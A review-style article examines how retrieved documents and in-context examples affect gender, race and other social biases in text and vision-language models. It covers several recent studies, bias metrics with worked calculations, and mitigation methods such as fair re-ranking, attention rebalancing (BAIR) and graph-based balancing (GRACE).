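Knowledge-CLIP may do little to reduce bias. The loss term that keeps it close to CLIP preserves useful knowledge, but it can also preserve stereotypes, such as the association between secretaries and women. ConceptNet could add more stereotypes, since training treats a triple about dishonest lawyers like any other. However, the model also learns explicit relations, which might make it rely less on what appears together in photographs. For example, it might identify a nurse more by uniform than by gender.

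A useful test would compare three models on the same portraits: the original CLIP, CLIP after longer training on the same data, and Knowledge-CLIP. The portraits would show men and women in the same uniforms, and the models would choose between captions such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor". If only Knowledge-CLIP made fewer errors on male nurses and female doctors, the likely cause would be its use of the graph. The test should also cover race and religion, because RoBERTa's gender scores improved after training on structured knowledge but some of its other scores got worse.

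## Giving language models retrieved text

When a system retrieves passages for a request, any bias in them reaches the model immediately. The experiments below used text-only tasks, so they are at most indirect evidence about systems that interpret or generate images.

### How a skew grows on its way to the answer

*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) measured gender balance at each stage of one system. The system retrieved text from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about historical figures. Each question offered a man and a woman as possible answers. One, for example, asked for a philosopher whose work had impact and offered Plato and Susanne Langer. Both answers are correct, so an even-handed system should choose men and women about equally often across 220 such questions. The table converts the study's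 scores into shares for Llama 3.1 8B, which never refused to choose.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies in the collection | 75% | 25% |
| First document retrieved | 90% | 10% |
| Answers without retrieval | 54% | 46% |
| Answers with one document | 90% | 10% |
| Answers with five documents | 83% | 17% |

Llama's answers were close to balanced without retrieval. The retriever increased the imbalance in the collection, and Llama's answers then matched the retriever's results. This was partly because Llama was instructed in the prompt to answer from the context, which makes it reasonable to choose Plato when given a document about Plato. The answers skewed toward men because nine out of ten of the top-ranked documents were about men.

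Retrieval can also make a model more balanced. For political questions, the same researchers retrieved from a collection with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. Llama's preference for liberal answers fell from 0.72 to 0.30 with one retrieved document, on a scale where 1 means every answer leans the same way. The effect of retrieval therefore depends on how skewed the documents are compared with the model.

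### Documents sorted by stereotype

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 64,142 sentences from nine bias datasets, treating each sentence as a document. The datasets pair stereotypes with their reversals, such as a claim that women can't drive and the same claim about men, so the researchers could give a model only stereotyped sentences, only anti-stereotyped ones, or a mixture. The system retrieved ten sentences for each BBQ question and presented them in the prompt as "social impressions," with a warning that they might contain stereotypes.

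The table gives Diff-Bias on ambiguous questions about gender, which is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of anti-stereotyped ones.

| Model | No retrieval | Stereotyped documents | Mixed documents | Anti-stereotyped documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −2.83 | 6.30 | 0.69 | −10.47 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
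| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias scores of all 16 models in the study, despite the warning. For ten of them, the 95 per cent confidence intervals with and without the documents did not overlap. A low score without retrieval did little to prevent an increase. The largest Qwen model was almost unbiased without retrieval, but its score rose more than GPT-3.5's did. The score of o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, rose by more than 7 points.

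Replacing stereotyped documents with anti-stereotyped ones lowered Mistral's score by almost 17 points, but the new score was further from zero, so the model was more biased, in the opposite direction. Three of the 16 scores, including o4-mini's, were higher with anti-stereotyped documents than with no retrieval, although Zhang and colleagues write that these documents reduced bias in every model.

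When half the sentences in the collection were stereotyped, retrieval made one model more biased and hardly affected another. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had a bias score of 10.0 without retrieval, 10.2 when none of the sentences were stereotyped, 15.4 when half were and 24.0 when all were. The 14-billion-parameter version scored −2.4 without retrieval, then −8.4, −3.1 and 4.6 with the same three mixtures. Retrieving three documents was enough to raise bias sharply, but going beyond five added little, perhaps because the later ones were less relevant.

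The choice of retriever mattered less than the collection. BM25, which searches for shared words, returned the smallest share of stereotyped sentences from the mixed collection (46 per cent), yet GPT-3.5 had its highest bias score with it (17.4). With Contriever, which compares vectors, 59 per cent of the sentences were stereotyped, but the score was only 9.8. The share of stereotyped sentences is therefore a poor predictor of their effect. However, GPT-3.5 with BM25 was the only one of 15 combinations of model and retriever whose bias on ambiguous questions clearly differed from the result without retrieval.

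The pattern mostly held in Chinese and Japanese. Across five models, stereotyped documents raised average gender bias from 9.0 to 31.8 in Chinese and from 1.5 to 11.2 in Japanese. Age bias did not rise in Japanese, where it was already 24.6. The documents were machine-translated from English, and about 16 per cent of a sample of the Japanese ones had lost their gender pronouns in translation. The results may therefore understate the effect of stereotypes originally written in Japanese.

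### When the question contains the answer

The documents usually had less influence when the context made the answer clear. Across the 16 models, stereotyped documents raised gender bias by an average of 8.4 points on ambiguous questions and 4.0 points on disambiguated ones.

But for four of these models, the increase was larger on disambiguated questions. Mistral's score rose from 0.5 to 14.1. GPT-3.5's rose from −9.3 to 7.1, so it went from being more accurate when the facts contradicted a stereotype to being more accurate when they matched one.

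### Spillover to other categories

The collection covered gender, race, age and religion, but Zhang and colleagues also tested two models on other categories. With stereotyped documents, Qwen2.5 7B's bias about physical appearance rose from 10.8 to 23.5, and GPT-3.5's bias about nationality rose from 17.8 to 24.1. Other biases changed little or not at all. GPT-3.5's bias about disability rose by 0.25 points, and Qwen's bias about sexual orientation stayed the same on ambiguous questions.

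The researchers call this intersectional bias, but that term usually refers to people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women, so "spillover" is more accurate here. Some of the spillover may come from how sentences are labelled in the datasets. For questions about nationality, 68 per cent of the retrieved sentences came from the race category, which may well include sentences about people from particular countries. The rise for physical appearance is harder to explain this way.

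Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested spillover more directly in *No Free Lunch*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a collection with biased documents about one category and fair documents about another, then tested the models on the second category. A developer might create this situation by cleaning up material on race and gender but overlooking nationality. GPT-4o became more biased about race when the documents on nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity were biased. GPT-4o mini's race and gender scores also worsened in some cases, but the biased documents in those cases were about different categories.

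Spillover did not always increase bias. Questions about religion and disability were the most vulnerable, while bias about physical appearance and socioeconomic status tended to fall when documents on other subjects were biased. Qwen showed the opposite effect for physical appearance. Each category had at most 100 documents, and there is no convincing account of which category affects which. In practice, cleaning the documents on gender does not guarantee fair answers about gender if the rest of the collection is biased.

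### Why clean documents can still do harm

Hu and colleagues also tried collections with no biased documents. They tested two Llama models and the two GPT-4o models on BBQ, predictions of students' reading scores, and conversations. Adding the clean documents still made the models less fair in many categories. On BBQ, the GPT-4o models became more biased about age, gender and socioeconomic status. The researchers attribute this to the models becoming more confident, since they gave fewer "unknown" answers and more biased ones after retrieval.

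The design of the clean documents probably contributed to the drop in abstention. Each was a BBQ story that contained the answer, followed by the correct answer. When the system retrieves five such stories for an ambiguous question, the prompt contains five similar accounts that each end by naming someone, which may make the model more likely to name someone too. An encyclopedia article would not have this effect, and a clean collection that included ambiguous stories with "unknown" as the answer might not either. The experiment shows that documents free of stereotypes can still discourage abstention, but not that every clean collection does so.

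Biographies from Wikipedia reduced abstention as well. In the test with Plato and Langer, Mistral refused every question without retrieval but only 0.9 per cent after reading one document. Google's Gemma refused 96.8 per cent without retrieval and 14.5 per cent with one document. Without retrieval, Gemma's bias score was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is close to zero only because refusals count as zero. The score implies that Gemma chose the man whenever it answered. Both options were correct in this test, so answering was not in itself a mistake, but on BBQ's ambiguous questions the same drop in refusals would produce unfounded claims about people.

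### Ordinary text seems to lower bias

In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) object that earlier studies retrieved only one or two sentences at a time, whereas real systems retrieve longer passages. They used ordinary text from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and from a random 0.5 per cent of C4, a large collection of web pages. They cut the text into chunks of about 250 words and gave the model the five chunks closest to each test sentence.

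Most of their results are for Llama 3 8B Instruct on sentences from StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, a third set of sentences about stereotypes. Each sentence has a gap, and the model chooses between a stereotyped word s and an anti-stereotyped word a. The score is the average of

max(0, log P(s) − log P(a)).

| | No retrieval | WikiText-103 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, overall | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
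| Llama 3, socioeconomic status | 2.07 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3, overall, with step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |
| Mistral 7B, overall | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.56 |

Retrieval lowered Llama's score overall and in nine of ten categories, but raised it by about a fifth for socioeconomic status. Parihar and Cheng suggest that varied context disrupts stereotyped predictions. The remaining bias was large. For a single sentence, a score of 2.72 would mean the stereotyped word was 15 times as probable as the other, and a score of 2.33 would mean it was 10 times as probable.

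Mistral showed no such improvement. Its overall score rose slightly with both sources, and its socioeconomic score rose from 1.44 to about 2.6. Both models are small, and the researchers ran each experiment only once, so it is unknown how much the scores vary by chance.

#### What the score cannot detect

The score replaces every negative difference with zero, so it does not show when the model's preference reverses. If the log-probability differences for two sentences are 3 and −1, the score is 1.5. If documents lower both differences by 4, to −1 and −5, the score falls to a perfect 0, although the model now prefers the anti-stereotyped word in both sentences.

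The score also falls when a model becomes less certain. If differences of 3 and −3 shrink to 2 and −2, the score drops from 1.5 to 1, but the model leans towards stereotypes as often as before. Adding more than a thousand words of loosely related text might well make the model less certain. The prompt with retrieval also included an instruction to choose on the basis of the documents. A test with irrelevant passages of the same length would have shown whether the content mattered.

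The researchers also found reductions on two tests of longer answers. One of these, HolisticBias, uses prompts that mention some kind of person and measures how much the emotional tone of the replies varies between descriptions. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.36 with WikiText-103. It fell in all 13 categories, and the largest drop, from 0.54 to 0.32, was in the category of invented words. Nobody has stereotypes about invented words, so much of the improvement may simply come from the model writing in a more even tone when given encyclopedia articles.

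### Reasoning over retrieved passages

Parihar and Cheng then asked Llama to explain its reasoning step by step and cite the documents before choosing a word. Without retrieval, reasoning raised the overall score only from 2.72 to 2.77, although the disability score rose from 3.40 to 5.14 and the age and gender scores fell slightly. With retrieval, reasoning raised the overall score to 3.41 or 3.53, well above the 2.72 without either.

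One explanation is that the model searches the passages for evidence for one of the options, and a stereotype is an easy way to connect a loosely related passage to an option. For instance, the model may have to choose between a Hispanic and an Asian player in a sentence about chess. If the retrieved articles mention Asian chess champions, a model that must cite evidence can cite them, although they have nothing to do with the player in question.

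Another possible explanation is that reasoning may make a model more certain of whichever word it has argued for, which would raise the score without any new tendency towards stereotypes. For example, if differences of 3 and −3 grow to 5 and −5, the score rises from 1.5 to 2.5. However, reasoning without retrieval did not raise the overall score much, so the greater certainty would have to come from combining reasoning with documents.

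The researchers also checked whether the explanations influenced the answers. They cut each explanation short at several points and made the model answer from what remained. These early answers matched the final one 60 per cent of the time, so the later reasoning often changed the result. They also report that 75 per cent of the words in the explanations came from the documents, but this figure is less informative because long passages contain most common words anyway.

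*FairI Tales* (2025), which covers stereotypes about groups in India, such as castes and religions, includes a small text-only test of step-by-step reasoning without retrieval. The ideal response was to refuse to choose an option. Step-by-step reasoning did not make Llama models refuse more often, and it made Mistral AI's Mixtral refuse slightly less often. Adding "none of the above" to the options raised refusals across the models.

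### Reconciling the two results

The choice of model cannot fully explain why the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Parihar and Cheng found different results, because both tested Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's bias almost tripled when it was given stereotyped sentences in one study and fell by about 15 per cent when it was given ordinary passages in the other.

The most likely reason is the content of the documents. Zhang and colleagues selected every sentence because it expressed a stereotype or its reversal, whereas a 250-word passage from Wikipedia may mention a group only in passing, or not at all. Their mixed collection is closer to ordinary text in that it does not lean one way, and with it Llama scored 6.8, barely above its 5.7 without retrieval. Length may also matter, since one stereotyped sentence has less influence among a thousand other words than in a list of ten sentences.

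The tests also measure different behaviour. On BBQ, the model can answer "unknown", so documents can increase bias by leading it to guess, whereas the fill-in sentences always require a choice. Diff-Bias becomes negative when a bias reverses, while the other score cannot fall below zero. A direct comparison would give the same model BBQ questions with both kinds of documents and report how often it gave each of the three answers. Until someone does this, the results are best treated as two separate findings, that stereotyped documents make text models more biased and that ordinary documents may make some of them slightly less biased.

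Operators still need to know which case applies to them. A company handbook probably resembles ordinary text, but searching web forums to answer a question about a religious group may return text much closer to the stereotyped sentences.

### Summaries and preference training

Summarising the documents before the model reads them is one of the simplest fixes. Hu and colleagues tested several common additions to retrieval on conversations with toxic documents. A summary by GPT-3.5 reduced toxicity the most, while reordering the documents by relevance had little effect. Zhang and colleagues asked for a neutral summary without stereotypes and compared this with preference training, which used 8,000 dialogues with two responses each to teach models to favour the less biased response. The table shows Diff-Bias on ambiguous gender questions.

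| Model | No retrieval | Stereotyped documents | Same documents, summarised | Same documents, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 10.0 | 24.0 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | −2.4 | 4.6 | −3.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | – | 10.1 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise preference training in their conclusion, but summaries reduced bias more in the smaller Qwen model. Neither method returned that model to its score without documents. In the larger model, summaries replaced the bias toward stereotypes with a similar-sized bias against them.

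Instructions and examples in the prompt did not reliably reduce bias. Adding four sample questions with unbiased answers raised GPT-3.5's bias score from 14.5 to 25.2. Another technique has the model answer a version of the question with neutral placeholders in place of the groups, then asks it to use that answer and ignore stereotypes when answering the original. This lowered GPT-3.5's score to zero but raised Qwen2.5 14B Instruct's from 4.6 to 16.8.

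More elaborate retrieval systems did not solve the problem either. A corrective system, which discards documents it classifies as wrong and searches again, raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 24.0 to 30.0. The researchers had switched off its web search, so the second search could only return more documents from the same stereotyped collection.

### Choosing documents to balance the answers

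Fair re-ranking changes which retrieved documents the model reads, and in what order. Zhao and colleagues begin by measuring how strongly each position in the list affects the answers. They approximate the bias of the output as

R = b + w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k,

where E₁ is the average gender balance of the documents in first place, from −1 (all about men) to 1 (all about women), w₁ is the influence of that position, and b is the model's own lean. Suppose b is −0.1, w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.3. If the documents in first place average −0.8 and those in second place −0.6, then R is −0.76. To make R zero, both positions would need an average of about 0.11, or 56 per cent women. Equal numbers would leave the model's own lean of −0.1 in place.

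*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) found the same thing by training retrievers with different amounts of bias. The bias of the answers rose linearly with the bias of the retriever, and the retriever that produced balanced answers was usually biased in the opposite direction from the language model. Such a retriever would suit only the language model it was tuned for, and could push a less biased model's answers too far the other way.

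Zhao and colleagues' method, FARO, looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted bias between −0.1 and 0.1. On the questions about historical figures, it changed Llama's bias from −0.80 to 0.02 with two documents. Relevance fell to 0.89, where 1 represents the most relevant documents available. Measured bias was within the target range in 9 of 12 combinations of model and number of documents. With five documents, three of the four models missed the target, and Gemma's bias was still −0.25. The method needs a group label for every document, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether less relevant documents lead to more wrong answers.

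### Opposite biases on different topics

A system can appear balanced because its biases on different topics cancel out. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions with one male and one female candidate, where the right answer was "both". When the model named only one, it tended to favour women on questions about human rights and men on questions about actors and filmmakers. Averaged across five topics, the gender difference was almost exactly zero.

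Their repair trains a separate re-ranker for each topic:

1. Measure which gender the system favours on that topic.
2. Show the model each retrieved document on its own, five times, and count how often it names the man or the woman.
3. Form pairs of documents in which one supports the disfavoured candidate more often than the other does.
4. Train the re-ranker to give the first document in each pair a higher score, with a penalty for moving far from its original scores.

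The training loss for a pair of documents is −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are their scores and σ converts the difference into a probability. This is again preference training, but the preferences are between documents and come from the language model's own answers, so nobody has to label the documents by gender.

Across nine topics, the average size of the gender difference fell by 51 per cent, from an already small 1.7 percentage points to 0.8. It fell by 40 per cent on a second dataset that the researchers had not used for training. Accuracy stayed about the same.

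The alternatives were less successful and could worsen bias on some topics. Correcting every topic in the same direction more than doubled the lean towards men on actors and filmmakers, from 2.1 to 5.0 points. Retrieving equal numbers of documents about men and women increased the average difference on the first dataset and reduced it on the second. Balanced documents may not help if many of them are about people other than the two candidates. Finding a candidate's article also did not ensure that the system favoured that candidate. On eight of the nine topics, the system was better at finding the woman's article than the man's, yet it favoured the man on four.

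### Writing a balanced collection

The largest improvement comes from documents written to counter stereotypes. In *CatRAG*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) compiled short statements, such as one that many nurses are men, and their system retrieved three for each BBQ question. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, retrieval alone reduced the bias score from 0.63 to 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1, and raised accuracy from 48.9 to 65.3 per cent. A second technique, which removes differences between words such as "man" and "woman" from the model's word vectors, lowered the bias score to 0.15 on its own. The two together lowered it to 0.01, with an accuracy of 81.2 per cent.

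It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the documents. The sample prompt for the full system also included an instruction to answer "not enough information" if the evidence was insufficient, which is the correct answer to every ambiguous question in BBQ. The paper reports comparing retrieval alone with the full system on 1,000 gender questions, but the starting figures of 48.9 per cent and 0.63 are its averages for all four categories. Elsewhere, it gives 52.3 per cent and 0.59 for gender alone.

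The researchers wrote their statements with BBQ's subjects in mind, although they left out direct answers. A general collection would rarely have a suitable statement for every question. Zhang and colleagues also found that a collection of anti-stereotypes pushed some models' bias scores past zero, which is another reason for caution. A stronger test would use a balanced collection compiled by people who had not seen the questions, and give the model the same instruction about insufficient evidence with and without the documents.

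## Giving retrieved knowledge to models that read images

Stereotyped content in documents made text-only models more biased. When a model also receives a picture, even a neutral and accurate passage can change the model's answers about people, because the passage draws some of its attention away from the picture.

### How text takes attention from a picture

A vision-language model of the common design places the picture's vectors, one for each patch, in the same sequence as the question and any retrieved text. To choose the next token, each layer gives every item i in the sequence a score e_i and converts the scores into attention weights:

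A_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j).

The weights determine how much each item contributes, and they always add up to 1. Suppose exp(e) adds up to 60 for the patches and 40 for the words, so the picture gets 60 per cent of the attention. If a retrieved passage adds another 100 to the words' total, the picture's share drops to 30 per cent.

Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, describe the change with two measures. Visual attention mass is the total weight on the n patches:

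M = Σ A_i, summed over the patches.

Visual attention sharpness measures how concentrated that weight is:

S = 1 − (−Σ Â_i log Â_i) / log n, where Â_i = A_i / M.

The sharpness S is 1 if all the visual attention is on one patch and 0 if it is spread evenly. For example, four patches with weights of 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 have a mass of 0.60 and a sharpness of about 0.10. If a passage halves all four weights, the mass falls to 0.30 and the sharpness stays the same. If the weights become 0.09, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07, the mass is again 0.30, but the sharpness is almost zero.

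Jung and Wang found that retrieved text lowered both the total attention on the image patches and the sharpness of that attention. They acknowledge that a longer prompt should lower the total anyway. The loss of sharpness is better evidence of interference, because extra words would not by themselves change how the remaining attention is divided among the patches.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, found a similar effect in four LLaVA and Qwen models. Relevant passages reduced the models' attention to the picture by 12 to 41 per cent and shifted some of the remaining attention from the part that mattered for the question to the background. The models then got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the passages.

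Less attention to the picture is not always harmful. On InfoSeek, a set of factual questions about pictures, retrieved passages raised one LLaVA model's accuracy from 8 to 44 per cent. ALFAR, an earlier method, assumes the opposite problem, that models pay too much attention to the picture and too little to the text. When Zhao and colleagues tested ALFAR on InfoSeek, it lowered that LLaVA model's accuracy to 38.7 per cent but raised a Qwen model's from 45.7 to 48.1. The right balance therefore depends on the model and on whether the answer is in the picture or in the text.

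### Neutral text and the wrong pronoun

Jung and Wang tested the effect on gender with photographs from *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 32,000 images. Trained annotators had labelled the people in the images by perceived gender and by 52 occupations and activities, such as hairdresser and guitarist. The model had to write a short story about the working day of the person pictured, such as a drummer, using "he" or "she". It did this once with the photograph alone and once with a gender-neutral Wikipedia introduction to the profession added. An answer was correct if its pronouns matched the gender label.

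For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was 84.91 per cent without the Wikipedia text and 84.34 per cent with it, which looks like no effect. But Jung and Wang also report two other rates:

correction rate = wrong answers that the text made right / all answers wrong without the text,

degradation rate = right answers that the text made wrong / all answers right without the text.

Qwen's correction rate was 26.62 per cent and its degradation rate was 5.41 per cent. The table applies the results to 1,000 images and adds a second model, DeepSeek-VL-7B.

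| Per 1,000 images | Right without text | Corrected by text | Spoiled by text | Right with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 849 | 40 of 151 | 46 of 849 | 843 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 902 | 30 of 98 | 24 of 902 | 909 |

The text changed whether Qwen's answer was right in about 86 cases, but the total number of right answers changed by only 6. Right answers were much less likely to become wrong than wrong answers were to become right, but Qwen started with more than five times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

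Some of the 86 changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Jung and Wang did not test unrelated text of the same length on these photographs, so it is unclear whether the content of the Wikipedia introduction mattered. The model's size is also uncertain, because the appendix gives the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

### Who gains and who loses

Jung and Wang do not report the results by gender or profession, so we can't tell whom the changed answers affected. Suppose that half of the 1,000 images showed women and half showed men, and that all 46 answers the text made wrong were about women and all 40 it corrected were about men. Accuracy would then fall by 9 points for women and rise by 8 points for men, while overall accuracy would still barely change. If both kinds of change were split evenly between women and men, the text would have made the model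 less reliable but not more biased.

According to Jung and Wang, the model ignores visible signs of gender and follows occupational stereotypes. If they are right, the spoiled answers should mostly be about people whose gender does not fit the stereotype of their profession, such as male hairdressers. FACET labels both gender and profession, so the researchers could check this with the answers they already have.

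Their explanation in terms of attention is also incomplete. The mass and sharpness of attention were statistically indistinguishable between answers that stayed right and answers that the retrieved text made wrong, so neither measure predicts which answers will go wrong. Jung and Wang conclude that many correct answers are right by luck, because models tend to copy from the end of the retrieved text, where the answer sometimes happens to be. Their evidence comes from reports on chest X-rays. Copying cannot explain the pronouns, since a gender-neutral introduction has no gender to copy. They also measured attention at the first word of each answer, but the first pronoun may come several words later.

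The prompt may have led the model to disregard the photograph. It called for fiction and described the image as part of a synthetic benchmark showing no real, identifiable person, although FACET consists of real photographs. The wording was the same with and without the Wikipedia text, so it cannot explain the difference on its own, but a plainer request might have reduced errors in both conditions.

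A correct pronoun also does not prove that the model based it on the person in the image. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, trained a classifier only on lists of the objects in FACET images, and it predicted the gender label correctly 70.6 per cent of the time, where chance was 50. When they hid a tenth of the objects, the gender gap in one Qwen model's answers to questions about personality, skills and jobs changed by 41 per cent of its original size. A retrieved passage could therefore change a pronoun by drawing the model's attention away from an object, such as a guitar, as easily as by drawing it away from a face.

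### Turning attention back to the picture

Jung and Wang's repair, called BAIR, adjusts the attention scores while the model reads the prompt, and leaves its weights unchanged:

1. Run the model on the picture and question without the retrieved text, and record the visual mass and sharpness.
2. Add the text and rescale the patches' scores until the sharpness matches the recorded value.
3. Add the same number to every patch's score to restore the mass. In the earlier example, the patches' total was 60, the words' total was 140 and the original share was 60 per cent. Adding 1.25 to each score multiplies the patches' total by 3.5, to 210, which is again 60 per cent of the whole.
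4. Lower the scores at the beginning or end of the text if they are higher than the text's average.

A separate setting controls how far the model moves towards the restored scores, and can also make the model attend to the picture more than it did originally.

With BAIR, Qwen's accuracy rose to 88.56 per cent, higher than without any text. Most of the gain came from corrected answers, which rose from 40 to 76 per 1,000 images. Spoiled answers, which BAIR was designed to reduce, fell only from 46 to 39. Jung and Wang's more detailed rates imply that BAIR prevented about 25 of the 46 spoiled answers but spoiled about 19 others that had been right both with and without the text. Extra attention to the picture might have helped even without retrieved text. Testing the same adjustment on photographs alone could show whether it does.

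Simpler fixes barely helped Qwen. Instructing it to trust the picture over the text gave 84.38 per cent. MAD-RAG, a method from Zhao and colleagues that repeats the question after the retrieved text and mixes in attention from the question's first occurrence, gave 84.41 per cent. MAD-RAG works better on general knowledge questions, where it raised a LLaVA model's accuracy from 65.5 to 70.2 per cent, although repeating the question alone raised it to 69.7 per cent.

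BAIR performed best, at 92.58 per cent, when combined with a method that changes how the model encodes word positions. For DeepSeek, however, BAIR alone raised accuracy only from 90.89 to 91.02 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence that BAIR reduces gender errors therefore comes mainly from one model.

The additional run increased the time per FACET image by 5 per cent, from 7.1 to 7.5 seconds, and the time per chest X-ray by 10 per cent. Memory use fell slightly because the program reused some calculations. The best strength for the adjustment varies between tasks, so a developer may need labelled examples to choose it. Developers also need the model's internal scores, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide.

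Restoring visual attention can also make the retrieved text less useful. On the chest X-rays, BAIR lowered the degradation rate from 13.6 to 8.4 per cent, but it also lowered the correction rate from 28.0 to 24.3 per cent. This trade-off could be worse for questions that cannot be answered from the picture, because more attention to the people shown might lead the model to guess more about them. Jung and Wang did not test such questions.

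### Should the pronoun match?

Gustafson and colleagues warn that nobody can determine a person's gender from a picture and that trying can harm people who are misgendered. Their labels record only whether someone's attributes seemed stereotypically male, stereotypically female, or neither. A story could avoid making a claim about the drummer's gender by using "they", but Jung and Wang's prompt doesn't allow this. Their test therefore cannot distinguish a model that is confident about a person's gender from one that would have avoided stating it.

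Matching the label is still a reasonable goal for some purposes. If nearly everyone would take the person in a photograph for a woman, and the model writes "he" because she is a drummer, the model has relied on a stereotype instead of the visual evidence. A test that never required a gendered word could miss this error.

Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, take the opposite approach. They count a caption with no gendered words as correct and separately report how often a model mentions gender. The second number is necessary because a model that wrote "person" in every caption would make no errors. It also has to be reported separately for men and women, because a model that wrote "he" for male drummers and "they" for female ones would never use a wrong pronoun, yet it would treat men as the default. The fairest test would allow neutral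 pronouns and report how often the model used right, wrong and neutral ones for each gender.

### Retrieved examples can reverse a bias

Systems can also retrieve examples, such as captioned photographs, to show a model how to do a task. Xiang and colleagues gave six vision-language models up to eight examples that showed only men, only women, or both. They measured bias as the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so a negative score means the model makes fewer errors on men.

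The examples affected the models most when they had to choose between "his" and "her" for a person at work. MiniCPM, an open model, scored −27.5 without examples and 27.2 after eight examples of women, so its bias reversed but stayed about the same size. Examples of one gender mainly increased errors about the other. In pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5 per cent of women after eight examples of men, compared with 9.7 per cent after eight examples of women.

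Choosing the examples most similar to the new photograph did not help. The collection had 538 photographs of men and 267 of women, and the retriever mostly returned photographs of men. The table shows the results for captions generated by Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision.

| Examples given to Phi-3.5-vision | Bias score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.09 |
| Eight, half men and half women | −0.75 |
| Eight, men only | −1.88 |
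| Eight, with the most similar pictures | −2.25 |
| Eight, with the most similar captions | −2.35 |

These differences are small, and the way the examples were chosen had little effect on two of the other models. Using a collection with equal numbers of men and women removed only part of the bias, because the pictures most similar to a given photograph can still be mostly of men. Automatic scores for caption quality barely changed, so a developer who monitored only those scores would not notice the shift in bias.

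In a third task, answering questions about pictures, the examples had almost no effect on the gender gap. Xiang and colleagues conclude that gendered examples influence bias only when the output contains gendered words. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only three models on this task, using questions about what a scene contains. An answer about who seems competent or trustworthy can reveal a stereotype without containing any gendered word.

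They also replaced the photographs in the examples with pictures generated from the same captions. This made most of the models mention gender less often. Among captions that did mention it, the bias usually fell slightly, at best from 2.5 to 1.6 points.

### GRACE: balancing the context with a graph

The methods described so far change how a model uses retrieved material. Zhang, Jiang and Zhao instead try to balance the material before the model receives it, using GRACE, a system they presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024. They illustrate the problem with a selfie of a man and a woman in which the man holds the phone. A retrieved text about Japanese selfie culture associates selfies with women. When asked who is taking the picture, an earlier system called Prophet answers "woman", while GRACE answers "man".

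GRACE works in five steps:

1. It combines features of the picture with knowledge from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and from the language model GPT-3.
2. It turns these into a context graph, whose nodes stand for things such as "man", "woman" and "phone" and whose links connect related nodes. Two fairness terms in the training loss push the graph towards balance.
3. A captioning program describes the graph in words.
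4. GRACE selects 20 solved questions from the training data. It prefers those with similar graphs and those that need similar reasoning, such as finding an object and then the person who holds it.
5. GPT-3 reads the description, the solved questions and the new question, and answers. It never sees the picture.

The first fairness term sorts the graph's features into groups, such as male and female, and penalises the distance between the groups' features. The second rewards variety in the links between groups:

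variety = 1 − Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where n_k is the number of paths of type k, such as from an object to a woman, and N is the total number of paths. If eight of ten paths lead to women and two to men, the variety is 0.36. An even split gives 0.56. A third loss term keeps the graph faithful to the picture. It is needed because perfect balance would be wrong for the selfie, where only one person is holding the phone.

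Zhang and colleagues measured bias with WEAT, the test of associations between vectors, where a lower score means less bias. They used three sets of visual questions. One, OK-VQA, requires outside knowledge, and the other two test whether a system can still answer correctly when the usual answer is wrong or rare.

| | Prophet | GRACE without the fairness terms | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, OK-VQA | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
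| WEAT, VQA-CP | 1.67 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| WEAT, GQA-OOD | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Accuracy, OK-VQA | 61.1% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy, VQA-CP | 53.4% | 54.9% | 57.4% |
| Accuracy, GQA-OOD (rare answers) | 49.5% | 48.9% | 50.1% |

A graph with no fairness terms had a higher WEAT score than Prophet on one set and slightly lower scores on the other two. The consistent reduction came from the fairness terms, so organising the knowledge as a graph was not enough. The remaining bias is large if the scores use WEAT's usual scale, which has a maximum of 2.

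When Zhang and colleagues changed how GRACE selects the solved questions, accuracy changed but every WEAT score stayed exactly the same. This suggests that they applied WEAT to the graph or its description, which do not depend on the selected questions. If so, the scores show that the context became more balanced, but not that GPT-3's answers became less biased.

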